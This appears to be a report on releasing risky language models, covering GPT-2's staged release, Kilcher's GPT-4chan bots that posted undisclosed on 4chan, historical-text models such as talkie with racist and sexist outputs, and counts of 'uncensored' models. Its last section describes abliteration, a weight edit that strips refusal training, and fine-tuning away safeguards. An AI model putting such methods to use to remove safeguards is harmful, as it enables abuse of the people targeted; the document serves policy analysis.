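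Very small models are useful where computing power is scarce. At two bytes per parameter, a 124-million-parameter model takes up about 250 megabytes and can run on an old phone without an internet connection. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs over 200 times as much computing per token. For someone who wants millions of short abusive posts, that difference could outweigh the few dollars saved in training. But the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 is already public, and fine-tuning it is easier than training a replacement. Training from scratch is better only if the trainer wants something that nobody has published, such as an even smaller network or a tokenizer built for a forum's slang.

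## Two disputed releases: GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4chan in 2022

OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, though anyone can now download and fine-tune the model. Matching it cost about $50,000 in computing at the time, so keeping the weights private seemed like a real obstacle to misuse. By 2022, fine-tuning a free model had become much easier. Kilcher made GPT-4chan that way, and Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, had to decide what to do about them after people had started downloading them.

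### Why OpenAI withheld the largest model

In February 2019 OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a paper, but withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the largest model to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

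OpenAI had little evidence for most of these fears, as Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, conceded in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He recalled that the company had studied how people judged synthetic news articles but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Clark told MIT Technology Review that developers of much more powerful AI would need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, approved of a gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare".

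### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI settled on a staged release in May, three months after the announcement.

| 2019 | What OpenAI published | What other groups had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124-million-parameter version, code for generating text | – |
| May | 355-million-parameter version, samples of text from all four sizes | The developers of Grover, a similar model, had announced it but withheld its larger versions |
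| August | 774-million-parameter version, a standard contract for sharing models | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5-billion-parameter version, a detector for its text | Brown University researchers had published a copy; larger models were public |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models with selected partners, including the Middlebury team that fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. It considered how easily people could use each size, whether anyone was misusing the sizes already public, and how soon others would publish an equivalent. It released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it believed many groups could already train a model as good.

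For a while other developers cooperated. In August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a model of the largest size, although several organisations could train one. Hugging Face and the Grover team had also decided to release their models in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model.

By November, OpenAI had less reason to withhold the largest model. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its release schedule to give the field a complete test case. Readers had rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version, 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence of misuse.

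OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model without as accurate a detector of machine-written text as it had hoped for. In August 2019 it had estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

### The students who copied GPT-2

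In June 2019 a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He thought that people would take machine-written misinformation more seriously if the technology were public, and asked readers to argue him out of publishing it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff didn't change his mind, but a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did. Leahy came to accept that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

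The copy turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy admitted to several beginner's mistakes, such as letting training text get into the test data. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, his model's perplexity was 109.47, compared with 8.63 for OpenAI's, which means his model typically gave the right word a probability of about 1% and OpenAI's about 12%. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He still withheld it, because someone could have used it as a starting point for a better model and because publishing it would have undermined his argument. His decision is evidence that a norm can persuade people, although he gave up very little by withholding a model this weak.

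Soon after OpenAI's August release, a group at Brown University published a working copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that it predicted text about as well as the original on most test collections. Two master's students with no language-modelling experience had adapted Grover's code, kept most of its settings, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI had kept its training code private, but this did little to prevent replication once another group's code was available.

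The Brown group gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that if two novices could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, so withholding it protected nobody. This argument was sound, as OpenAI had already found more than five replications. The second was that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them. This argument was weaker, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples of text from each model at each setting, and people could already use those to train detectors without the weights. They did need the weights to study fine-tuned versions, whose text is harder to detect.

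Both student projects ran on computing that Google donated. Gokaslan and colleagues quoted a figure of $50,000, which was the market value of the computing. Leahy said that he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on cloud services and worked for about 200 hours, and that Google had not asked for formal qualifications. Money was therefore a small obstacle, even in 2019, for a student who could get into Google's programme. Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI and still failed, so skill and working code mattered more.

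### What the delay achieved

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Howard (2019), a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated that ten rented servers with eight graphics chips each could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. Someone with less money could buy eight gaming cards and a computer for about $20,000 and wait ten months. Howard expected the first replication to take at least a couple of months, and thought this time to prepare was worth having. Security researchers similarly give people time to prepare before publishing details of a software flaw.

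Howard worried more that small organisations trying to expose foreign propaganda would be left without the model. A foreign government trying to influence an election could easily find $100,000, but these organisations could not. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

The delay gave people about six months to prepare before the Brown group published its copy. During that time, OpenAI's partners studied misuse, bias and detection, and other developers tried staged releases. There is little sign that the delay prevented any harm. Clark writes that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted eventually happened, but mostly years later and with much better models. They became common once chatbots made the technology simple to use. In Clark's view, the most disruptive use by 2024 was producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not predicted.

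Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because it made people want to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown group's subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", supports this. Grover, another of Clark's examples, is poor evidence for it, because its developers initially withheld their largest versions, as OpenAI had.

Clark's last lesson from the episode is that "[y]ou cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. In June 2024 he estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 to $250. He was slightly early, since Karpathy's run the following month cost $672, but Jordan trained one for $233 that October. However, falling costs did not end OpenAI's nine-month delay, during which the price would only have halved at the average rate since 2019. Clark's argument is much stronger against controls meant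 to last for years.

### Kilcher's bots and Hugging Face's response

Kilcher released his video about GPT-4chan on 3 June 2022. The model was fine-tuned on 3.3 million threads from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/. The threads dated from 2016 to 2019, and academics had published them as a research dataset.

He then used the model to post on the same board. Nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of all posts there that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Users took a few days to work out that they were dealing with bots. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, reports that Kilcher then adjusted the bots and sent them back. They wrote about 30,000 posts in total.

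Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, code for running the model on a server, and a website where people could try it. He did not release the code for the bots. The Gradient reports that he had contacted Hugging Face before uploading the weights, but the company had not finished building its gating feature. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later said that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

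At first Hugging Face left the weights available. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model write so many unfiltered posts. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that he disapproved of the bots but thought researchers could learn from the model. The company had decided to keep the model available as long as Kilcher's video and model card warned about its problems and the demo on its page stayed off.

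Turning off the demo restricted the less dangerous kind of access. Another user pointed out that the demo produced one reply at a time, while someone with the weights could generate and post text automatically. Several people asked Hugging Face to suspend downloads until it could gate them. Hugging Face rushed out a first version of the gate on 7 June, four days after the video, and soon afterwards disabled downloads altogether.

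Fortune (2022) reported more than 1,000 downloads of GPT-4chan before Hugging Face intervened, and The Gradient reported more than 1,400 before the model became unavailable. One user had already put the weights on the Internet Archive and the accompanying files on GitHub, and posted the links in KCramer's discussion. Others shared copies through Reddit, Twitter and Kilcher's Discord server.

OpenAI started with the tightest restrictions on GPT-2 and loosened them in stages, so it could still reconsider before each stage. Hugging Face tightened its restrictions on GPT-4chan after people already had the weights. Disabling downloads made the model harder to find and probably kept it from some casual users.

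### Why GPT-4chan did well on a test of truthfulness

Delangue cited the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions, as one reason for keeping it up. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Kilcher described it as more truthful than GPT-3.

All three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, as The Gradient points out. They had learned to repeat popular misconceptions, so they tended to choose the wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-J on forum posts probably weakened this tendency, which moved its answers closer to random and raised its score. By that logic, fine-tuning it on meaningless strings of characters could have raised the score further.

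GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But the test counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood, so a model can score well even with irrelevant answers. A version of GPT-3 graded the answers and may have been unreliable on 4chan slang.

Vee credits Kilcher with a legitimate contribution, since a high score from such a toxic model casts doubt on the test. Kilcher later said this had been his point, but The Gradient found no earlier statement from him saying so.

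A later model gives some support to The Gradient's explanation. The developer frzr-labs continued pretraining Qwen 2.5, a much stronger 7-billion-parameter model, on /pol/ threads. Its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.33 to 48.54. frzr-labs attributes the drop to conspiracy theories and satire in the training text, but the model also lost 8.52 points on a mathematics test, which suggests a general loss of ability. If training on 4chan mostly makes answers more random, it would raise the score of a model that starts below chance and lower the score of a model that starts above it.

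### The argument about the bots

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Australia, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, but had no objection to training a model on 4chan and testing it in private. The message board has many teenage users, and Oakden-Rayner argued that no ethics committee would let researchers expose them to machine-written hate speech, given the known risk of radicalisation.

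Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber playing a prank, and that his bots were among the mildest things on 4chan. He insisted that nobody there had been hurt, since users expect both bots and abuse. He had no measurements to support this, and his critics had little data. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, tried the demo four times, got offensive or conspiratorial replies three times, and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

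The objection about consent doesn't depend on those numbers, because research ethics requires consent before anyone knows whether an experiment will do harm. Kilcher's project was close enough to research for the objection to apply. According to The Gradient, he had originally planned a paper on whether 4chan users could tell the bots from people, and he offered logs of the conversations to AI researchers. This weakens his better defence, which was that he wasn't doing research, although no ethics board had authority over him because he wasn't working for a university.

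On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both professors at Stanford, published a letter condemning the deployment. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories' employers. The signatories included Miles Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, and two of the academics who had collected the /pol/ threads. Liang and Reich acknowledged that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had posted the output deceptively and without adequate reason.

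A writer for Analytics India Magazine thought, in *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, that hundreds of people condemning one independent researcher looked like a mob. Vee raises a more practical problem. The signatories mostly worked for universities and large companies and were appealing to the norms of an "AI community". Thousands of hobbyists with free models and free data do not belong to that community and have no reason to care about its disapproval. Kilcher seemed to enjoy the criticism and joked on Twitter that he had "Rick rolled" the ethicists.

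Leahy had responded very differently to criticism in 2019. He asked for objections before releasing anything, and people spoke to him privately and politely. Kilcher's critics could respond only after he had released the model, and most did so in public. Polite early contact may well work better, but these two cases can't show that, because Leahy's model was also weak and he was willing to change his mind. Hugging Face was the only organisation that heard from Kilcher in advance, and it didn't use the opportunity to delay him.

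### The argument about the weights

When Oakden-Rayner asked Hugging Face to restrict the model, Kilcher demanded a single example of actual harm from its availability that people could not have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". This is an early version of the marginal-risk argument, and it deserves a more careful answer than it got at the time.

The first of the two things he was asking for was a documented case of harm, only three days after the release. As The Gradient objects, someone who publishes a kit for making malware can't defend it a few days later by saying that nobody has yet reported an attack. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that this was enough. Misuse would also be hard to trace, since a short anonymous post doesn't show which model wrote it.

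His other condition, that the harm be impossible with existing models, is too strict, because a release can add to harm by making it easier to cause. Unlike a list of swear words, GPT-J can hold a conversation, and someone with machine-learning skills could have fine-tuned it on the same public threads, but GPT-4chan saved people that work. The Gradient argues that this would matter most to a programmer who knew little about AI, and that the server code made the model even easier to use.

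Kilcher answered that the hard part was posting automatically. He had withheld the code for that, most websites require users to log in, and even 4chan had blocked him. He also said that the model was hard to direct at a particular target. These obstacles limit a large campaign of abuse, but they matter less to someone who wants a few hundred hateful replies and is willing to paste them in by hand.

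The saving is now very small. By the same arithmetic as the earlier examples, fine-tuning GPT-J on 50 million tokens of forum posts would cost about $8 in computing today. In 2022, Kilcher's whole project took about three months, including the bots and the evaluation, so a finished model was worth more then. On balance, publishing the weights probably added a modest risk.

The case for publishing them openly was weak too. Researchers can use such a model to generate examples for training hate-speech filters, but Kilcher could have supplied it by email, as he did with his logs. The Gradient lists four earlier projects, including ToxiGen, that trained or used models to generate hate speech, and none had released a model trained for that purpose. Oakden-Rayner suggested copying medical research, where researchers apply for sensitive datasets, describe their project and sign an agreement. For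 one collection of patient records, they must also take a course in research ethics. Such a procedure would have kept most of the benefit and excluded most of the people least able to make their own copy, though it would not have stopped a skilled person with a grudge.

Cramer pointed out that Kilcher had used GPT-J because OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 would have prevented the project. Those restrictions couldn't stop him from using another developer's model.

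### GPT-4chan's successors and the hub's rules

Hugging Face now hosts newer models trained on 4chan. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, announced two of them, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, based on open models from Meta and the French company Mistral. v2ray wanted to talk to an imitation of 4chan without visiting the site. The training posts date mostly from 2023 and come from boards other than /pol/, so the models may be less hateful than Kilcher's. v2ray asks people to use them only for research and to moderate the output before posting it online.

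frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, the model based on Qwen 2.5, is a closer successor. frzr-labs trained it on more than 2 million /pol/ threads from the dataset that Kilcher had used, and promises access only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy it can verify.

| Model | Starting point | 4chan text | Access on Hugging Face | Main condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | /pol/, 2016–2019 | Disabled by Hugging Face in 2022 | Kilcher advised against deploying it without strict limits |
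| v2ray's models | Llama 3.1, 8 billion; Mistral Small, 24 billion | Other boards, mostly 2023 | Public links, no approval step announced | Research only; moderate output before posting |
| Yotsuba | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | /pol/, 2016–2019 | Case-by-case approval | Nobody may receive output without agreeing to it |

Judging by these models, Hugging Face doesn't treat training on 4chan as a reason to remove or even gate a model. It mostly leaves such decisions to the owner, but it can intervene, as it did with GPT-4chan. In its notice on that model's page, Hugging Face calls it misuse to use the model to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on websites that prohibit bots. That rule covers only how people use the output, and Hugging Face can't enforce it on copies people have already downloaded.

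Controls that rely on model owners work best when those owners are conscientious. frzr-labs and v2ray both showed some caution: frzr-labs gated its /pol/ model, and v2ray left /pol/ out. A less cautious owner could upload a /pol/ model without a gate, and it would stay available at least until somebody complained. With GPT-4chan in 2022, that took four days, during which the model was downloaded more than 1,000 times, even though a popular video had drawn attention to it. An unpublicised model might go unnoticed for much longer, though it would also attract fewer users.

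frzr-labs deals with bots and weights separately, which Hugging Face had failed to do at first in 2022. It restricts the weights with its gate. It also forbids users to post the output in public or send it to anyone who hasn't agreed to receive it, which would rule out an experiment like Kilcher's. It offers a demo on its own website, where it can block people who abuse it. This is the opposite of Hugging Face's first response to GPT-4chan, which was to turn off the demo and leave the weights available.

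frzr-labs forbids users to send the weights to anyone "without their prior consent", meaning the recipient's consent, so an approved researcher could pass Yotsuba to anyone who wanted it and had acknowledged the disclaimer. A person whom frzr-labs turned down could also train a close equivalent, since Qwen 2.5 and the original threads are both public. Few people seem to have gained access so far, since the model's page shows six downloads in a month.

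## Models trained only on historical text

Historians, economists and hobbyists have built the clearest examples of models trained from scratch on a narrow corpus. They train only on text from before a chosen year, so their models write like old books and repeat those books' racism and sexism. Most of the teams have published their weights, but one in Zurich announced in December 2025 that it would give access only to researchers.

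### Sizes, texts and prices

The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They used nothing published after 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

Ranke-4B is a family of models from the universities of Zurich and Cologne, named after the historian Leopold von Ranke. According to daily.dev, each model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with a cut-off of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. Michael Hla made GPT-1900 with nanochat on eight H100s. It has 1.68 billion parameters, according to the model card *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)*. Hayk Grigorian's TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, has grown from 16 million parameters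 to 1.2 billion. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, the best-documented of these projects, which was trained mostly on books from Harvard's library.

The 6 × N × D formula, with the same chip speed and $3 hourly rent as in the earlier estimates, gives a rough price for each:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Text | Operations | Price |
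|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | English, before 1931 | 2.0 × 10²² | $85,000 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 140 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | $25,000 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Five cut-offs, 1913–1946 | 1.9 × 10²¹ per model | $8,000 per model |
| GPT-1900 | 1.68 billion | 22 or 44 billion | English, before 1900 | 1.2–2.4 × 10²⁰ | $500–$1,000 |
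| TimeCapsuleLLM v2 | 1.22 billion | about 22 billion | London, 1800–1875 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | $700 |

The estimates in the last two rows are the least certain. Hla's model card for GPT-1900 lists 22 billion tokens and two passes but doesn't make clear whether the 22 billion counts both. The network's width and depth imply that only about 0.9 billion of its parameters are used in multiplication. The estimate leaves out the rest, which are in lookup tables that need almost no computing. The token count for TimeCapsuleLLM assumes one pass over Grigorian's 90 gigabytes of text.

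These prices cover a single training run, but the talkie team did at least two, because it also trained a "modern twin" on web text with the same amount of computing. Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving supported talkie, the cloud company Lambda gave the Zurich team credits, and Luo and colleagues used a British public supercomputer. Hobbyists can work on a much smaller scale than these projects. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) put the total cost of a 340-million-parameter model of pre-1900 English at about $80.

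For smaller languages, a shortage of text limits training more than cost does. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) points out that an existing collection of one million words of nineteenth-century Polish is enough to train a model of only about 100,000 parameters. The project gathered 3.1 billion words, which at the same ratio would be enough for about 300 million.

Reaching GPT-2's level has taken far more computing with historical text than with modern text. Luo and colleagues compared five historical models with the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely ending to an everyday situation. Only talkie matched GPT-2, scoring 49.8% to its 48.8%, and talkie took about 500 times as much computing as a nanochat run that reaches GPT-2's CORE score. TypewriterLM took about 150 times as much and scored 36.1%. Differences in training methods account for some of the gap.

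The test also favours models trained on modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 of the questions in 1800s prose, GPT-2's score fell from 48.2% to 41.2% and TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%.

### Why prompting a modern model is not enough

A modern chatbot asked to answer as a Londoner of 1913 has still learned about the two world wars. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove that hindsight. They compare the chatbot to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot forget the Holocaust. *Wieszcz-XIX* makes the same point about vocabulary, noting that a model trained only on old text has no later words to suppress.

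A modern model's knowledge of later events matters most in research on prediction. If the model is told that the year is 1913 and forecasts a European war, it may be repeating information about the First World War from its training data. Göttlich and colleagues describe a team that used prompts to assign a model a date and added checks to catch anachronisms. That team now plans to train its own model on old text, which suggests that it was not satisfied with prompting, even with the checks.

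Historical models also allow cleaner tests of reasoning. Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few Python programs, which no text from before 1931 could have contained, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were about this simple. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the more ambitious test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

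The case for using these models to simulate interviews with people from the past is weaker, though many people are more interested in that use. In iamwil's Hacker News thread *History LLMs* (2025), one reader called it "a seance masquerading as science", because the answers average over whichever published works survived and were scanned. Göttlich and colleagues accept that archives are lopsided and say that the models do not replace historians. Measuring how well a base model predicts a text is sounder than interviewing a chatbot, since the result doesn't depend on how someone later trained the model to converse.

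Luo and colleagues computed the loss per byte on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' loss began to rise around the cut-off year and stayed higher for later events, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed flat.

### Scanning errors, leaks and modern instruction data

Nearly all of this text comes from scanned paper, and scanning software makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old works in two forms, one transcribed by people and one by conventional software. For a given amount of computing, the machine-read text gave 30% of the performance of the human-transcribed text. Simple automatic clean-up raised that to 70%. Newer transcription software based on language models is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, so the text is no longer purely historical. A version of TimeCapsuleLLM still produced the phrase "Digitized by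 Google".

Text from after a model's cutoff date also gets into the training data through wrong dates, modern introductions and footnotes. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It can also produce details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library catalogue that dated every volume in a series to the year the series began. The Zurich team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible.

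To estimate how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 events and had a modern model grade the answers. The chat version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. TimeCapsuleLLM gave no correct information about events after its cut-off, but it also got almost nothing right about its own period, so the result is not evidence that its training data was free of later text. Leaked social attitudes would be harder to find than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no answer key for them.

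The hardest problem is teaching the models to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first turned etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias into questions and answers. They then used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's replies and trained talkie to produce replies that Claude would grade highly. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the bulleted style of modern web articles. The Zurich team used GPT-5 with some care, according to a participant in the discussion *History LLMs*.

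Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if all its words and numerals appeared in a passage from before 1913, except for a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model wrote only the first thousand questions. The resulting chatbot beat GPT-1900, which had learned from freely written modern answers, in 46.5% of comparisons, so the restriction made performance only slightly worse.

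This training is relevant to anyone who quotes these chatbots on race or women, because Claude's preferences may have softened talkie's replies. Nobody has published a comparison that would measure the effect.

### What the models say about race, women, empire and fascism

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The reply was that it would not, and that "Black and white should be kept separate." Another reply described women as intellectually inferior to men. The only evidence on empire is a general impression from Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, which likened the model to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, well read and "full of bad ideas". A reader of the Zurich team's samples found them tame for the period.

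Evidence on fascism is even more limited. The texts used to train talkie end eight years after Mussolini took power and two years before Hitler did. Polay and colleagues report that Reddit users kept asking it to predict Hitler's rise. The Ranke-4B models with cut-offs in 1933, 1939 and 1946 would be much more informative, but outsiders can't test them.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have published a toxicity score for any of the historical models, or counted how often they give bigoted answers to neutral questions. The usual toxicity classifiers might also miss much of the bigotry. talkie's reply about the professor contains no insults or swear words and is framed as concern for the child, so a classifier trained to find abusive comments could rate it as mild.

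Polay and colleagues, who study history and computing at Canadian universities, worry less about abuse than about users getting a false picture of history. The project advertises "an LM from 1930", and a casual user could take talkie's remark about women as what everyone believed then, when it mostly reflects the white elite whose writing was published. The date is also misleading because 1930 is only when the texts stop, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes, and the replies blend many decades.

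### Open weights and the Zurich plan

The talkie team released its base model, its chat model and the modern twin in April 2026. The two historical models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, as Willison noted in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Duvenaud told the podcast Hard Fork that the team wanted everything to be public, and that a 1930 cut-off avoided nearly all legal trouble. The release post includes a two-sentence warning that the output may offend.

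The team did not train talkie to avoid bigoted answers, because it saw that as putting a "thumb on the scale". Polay and colleagues object that choosing the texts had already biased the model. Their objection to the corpus is fair, but training talkie to give modern answers would ruin it for research. After the release, the team added a filter to its website that hides flagged replies behind a button marked "Show it anyway". This leaves the model unchanged for researchers and gives casual users some warning, but people who download the weights don't get the filter.

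The official download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, lists eight fine-tuned versions by others. *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)* is a copy of the model in a more convenient format, and the hosting site cnb.cool has a copy of the talkie-lm page. Levine promised to share the training text or the scripts to rebuild it, but Polay and colleagues reported in July that the team had not done so. In their April announcement, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a larger model, at the level of GPT-3, that summer.

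The Zurich team said it was developing a "responsible access framework" to let scholars use Ranke-4B while preventing misuse. It intended to keep the models' racism and misogyny because historians need to study how people expressed such views, and it cited these views as a reason to restrict access. It also promised to publish its data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model), but never explained how it could do this and still restrict access. Around May 2026, SourcePulse's *history-llms* found that nothing was available and that the project's files had not changed in five months. There is no sign of a release since.

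Most of the other teams released their models, as talkie's team did. Hla's download includes the optimizer's saved state, which makes it easier to continue training the model. Luo and colleagues published both their models and their data, and promised warnings and guardrails for later, more capable versions. Bromley (2026), in *large lariat model*, withheld a model for a different reason: it only recognises the writing of the 1920s humorist Will Rogers.

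Luo and colleagues discuss Ranke-4B but leave it out of their tests, presumably because the Zurich delay kept them from getting it. The delay has little apparent benefit, since anyone who wants bigoted prose from before 1931 can download talkie, which is three times the size. The Zurich models with later cut-offs might add fascist and wartime propaganda, so the case for gating them is stronger than for the 1913 model.

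### Could a rule separate talkie from GPT-4chan?

talkie's makers collected racist text because it came with the libraries they wanted, while Kilcher chose a forum notorious for it. That difference is a good reason to judge the people differently. It is a poor basis for a rule about weights, because purposes are easy to claim and don't bind whoever downloads the file. Even GPT-4chan began with plans for a paper and used a dataset that academics had published.

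A rule based on the age of the text would be easy to evade. A model trained entirely on Ku Klux Klan pamphlets and race-science tracts from before 1931 would satisfy it as well as talkie does. A limit on the share of hateful text would exclude that model and probably allow talkie, whose sources include patents and scientific journals. But a model hub could apply such a limit only if developers disclosed their training text, and the talkie team hasn't. Someone would also have to decide whether older texts, such as Victorian travel books, count as hateful.

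Testing a model's output, regardless of its makers' intent, looks more promising. A hub could give each model thousands of ordinary prompts, about cooking or the weather, and count the abusive replies. A forum model would probably give many, while talkie would probably give few, since its known bigoted replies were to questions about race and women. The hub could then gate the models that are abusive without provocation and ask for a clear historical label on the rest.

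Such a test would apply only to the uploaded version. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning talkie on 50 million tokens of selected racist tracts would cost about $16.

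## Observed use and documented harm

Anyone with modest skills can now strip the safety training from an open model, or fine-tune it on racist tracts, for a few dollars. People have published models without safety training from more than a thousand Hugging Face accounts, and users have downloaded them tens of millions of times. How people use these models is much harder to observe. Terrorists have used AI to plan attacks, but the tools researchers name are mostly ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those researchers do not seem to have reported any harm from a GPT-2-class model trained from scratch.

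### Counting uncensored models

Researchers call a model "uncensored" if it has no working training in refusing harmful requests. Some people make one by fine-tuning an existing model on examples that contain no refusals. Others use abliteration, which edits the model's weights to remove a single direction in its internal numbers that refusals largely depend on. This stops most refusals without further training. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that does this with a single command. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs, found about 89 new uncensored models per month before the tool came out and about 338 per month afterwards.

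| Count | Data up to | How the researchers found the models | Total | Commonest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 repositories | 8.1 billion parameters |
| Lin and colleagues | published August 2025 | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 models | – |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and the pages of known makers | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies | 3–8 billion (41% of entries) |
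| NPR | May 2026 | Hugging Face's own listing | over 6,000 abliterated models | – |

The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". The search terms also included "roleplay", so the count probably included some models made for writing fiction. To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 of the models. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

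Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from 1,218 known uncensored models and trained a program to find more by tracing which models came from which and which datasets their makers had used. The program can find uncensored models that aren't advertised as such. The team checked 84 of the results at random, and all were uncensored. But the paper's definition of uncensored covers any model without safeguards, including ones that never had them, such as OpenAI's original GPT-2. The most popular model on the paper's list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that people download for many reasons.

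10a Labs used GPT-5 to separate original models from copies that other people had compressed to run on home computers, and found 2.4 copies for every original. This is the most useful of the counts, though nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against a human's.

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 8,608 repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because a person who rents a fresh cloud machine every day may download the same model each time, and a company that sells access to an uncensored model can serve thousands of customers from one download. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of the repositories.

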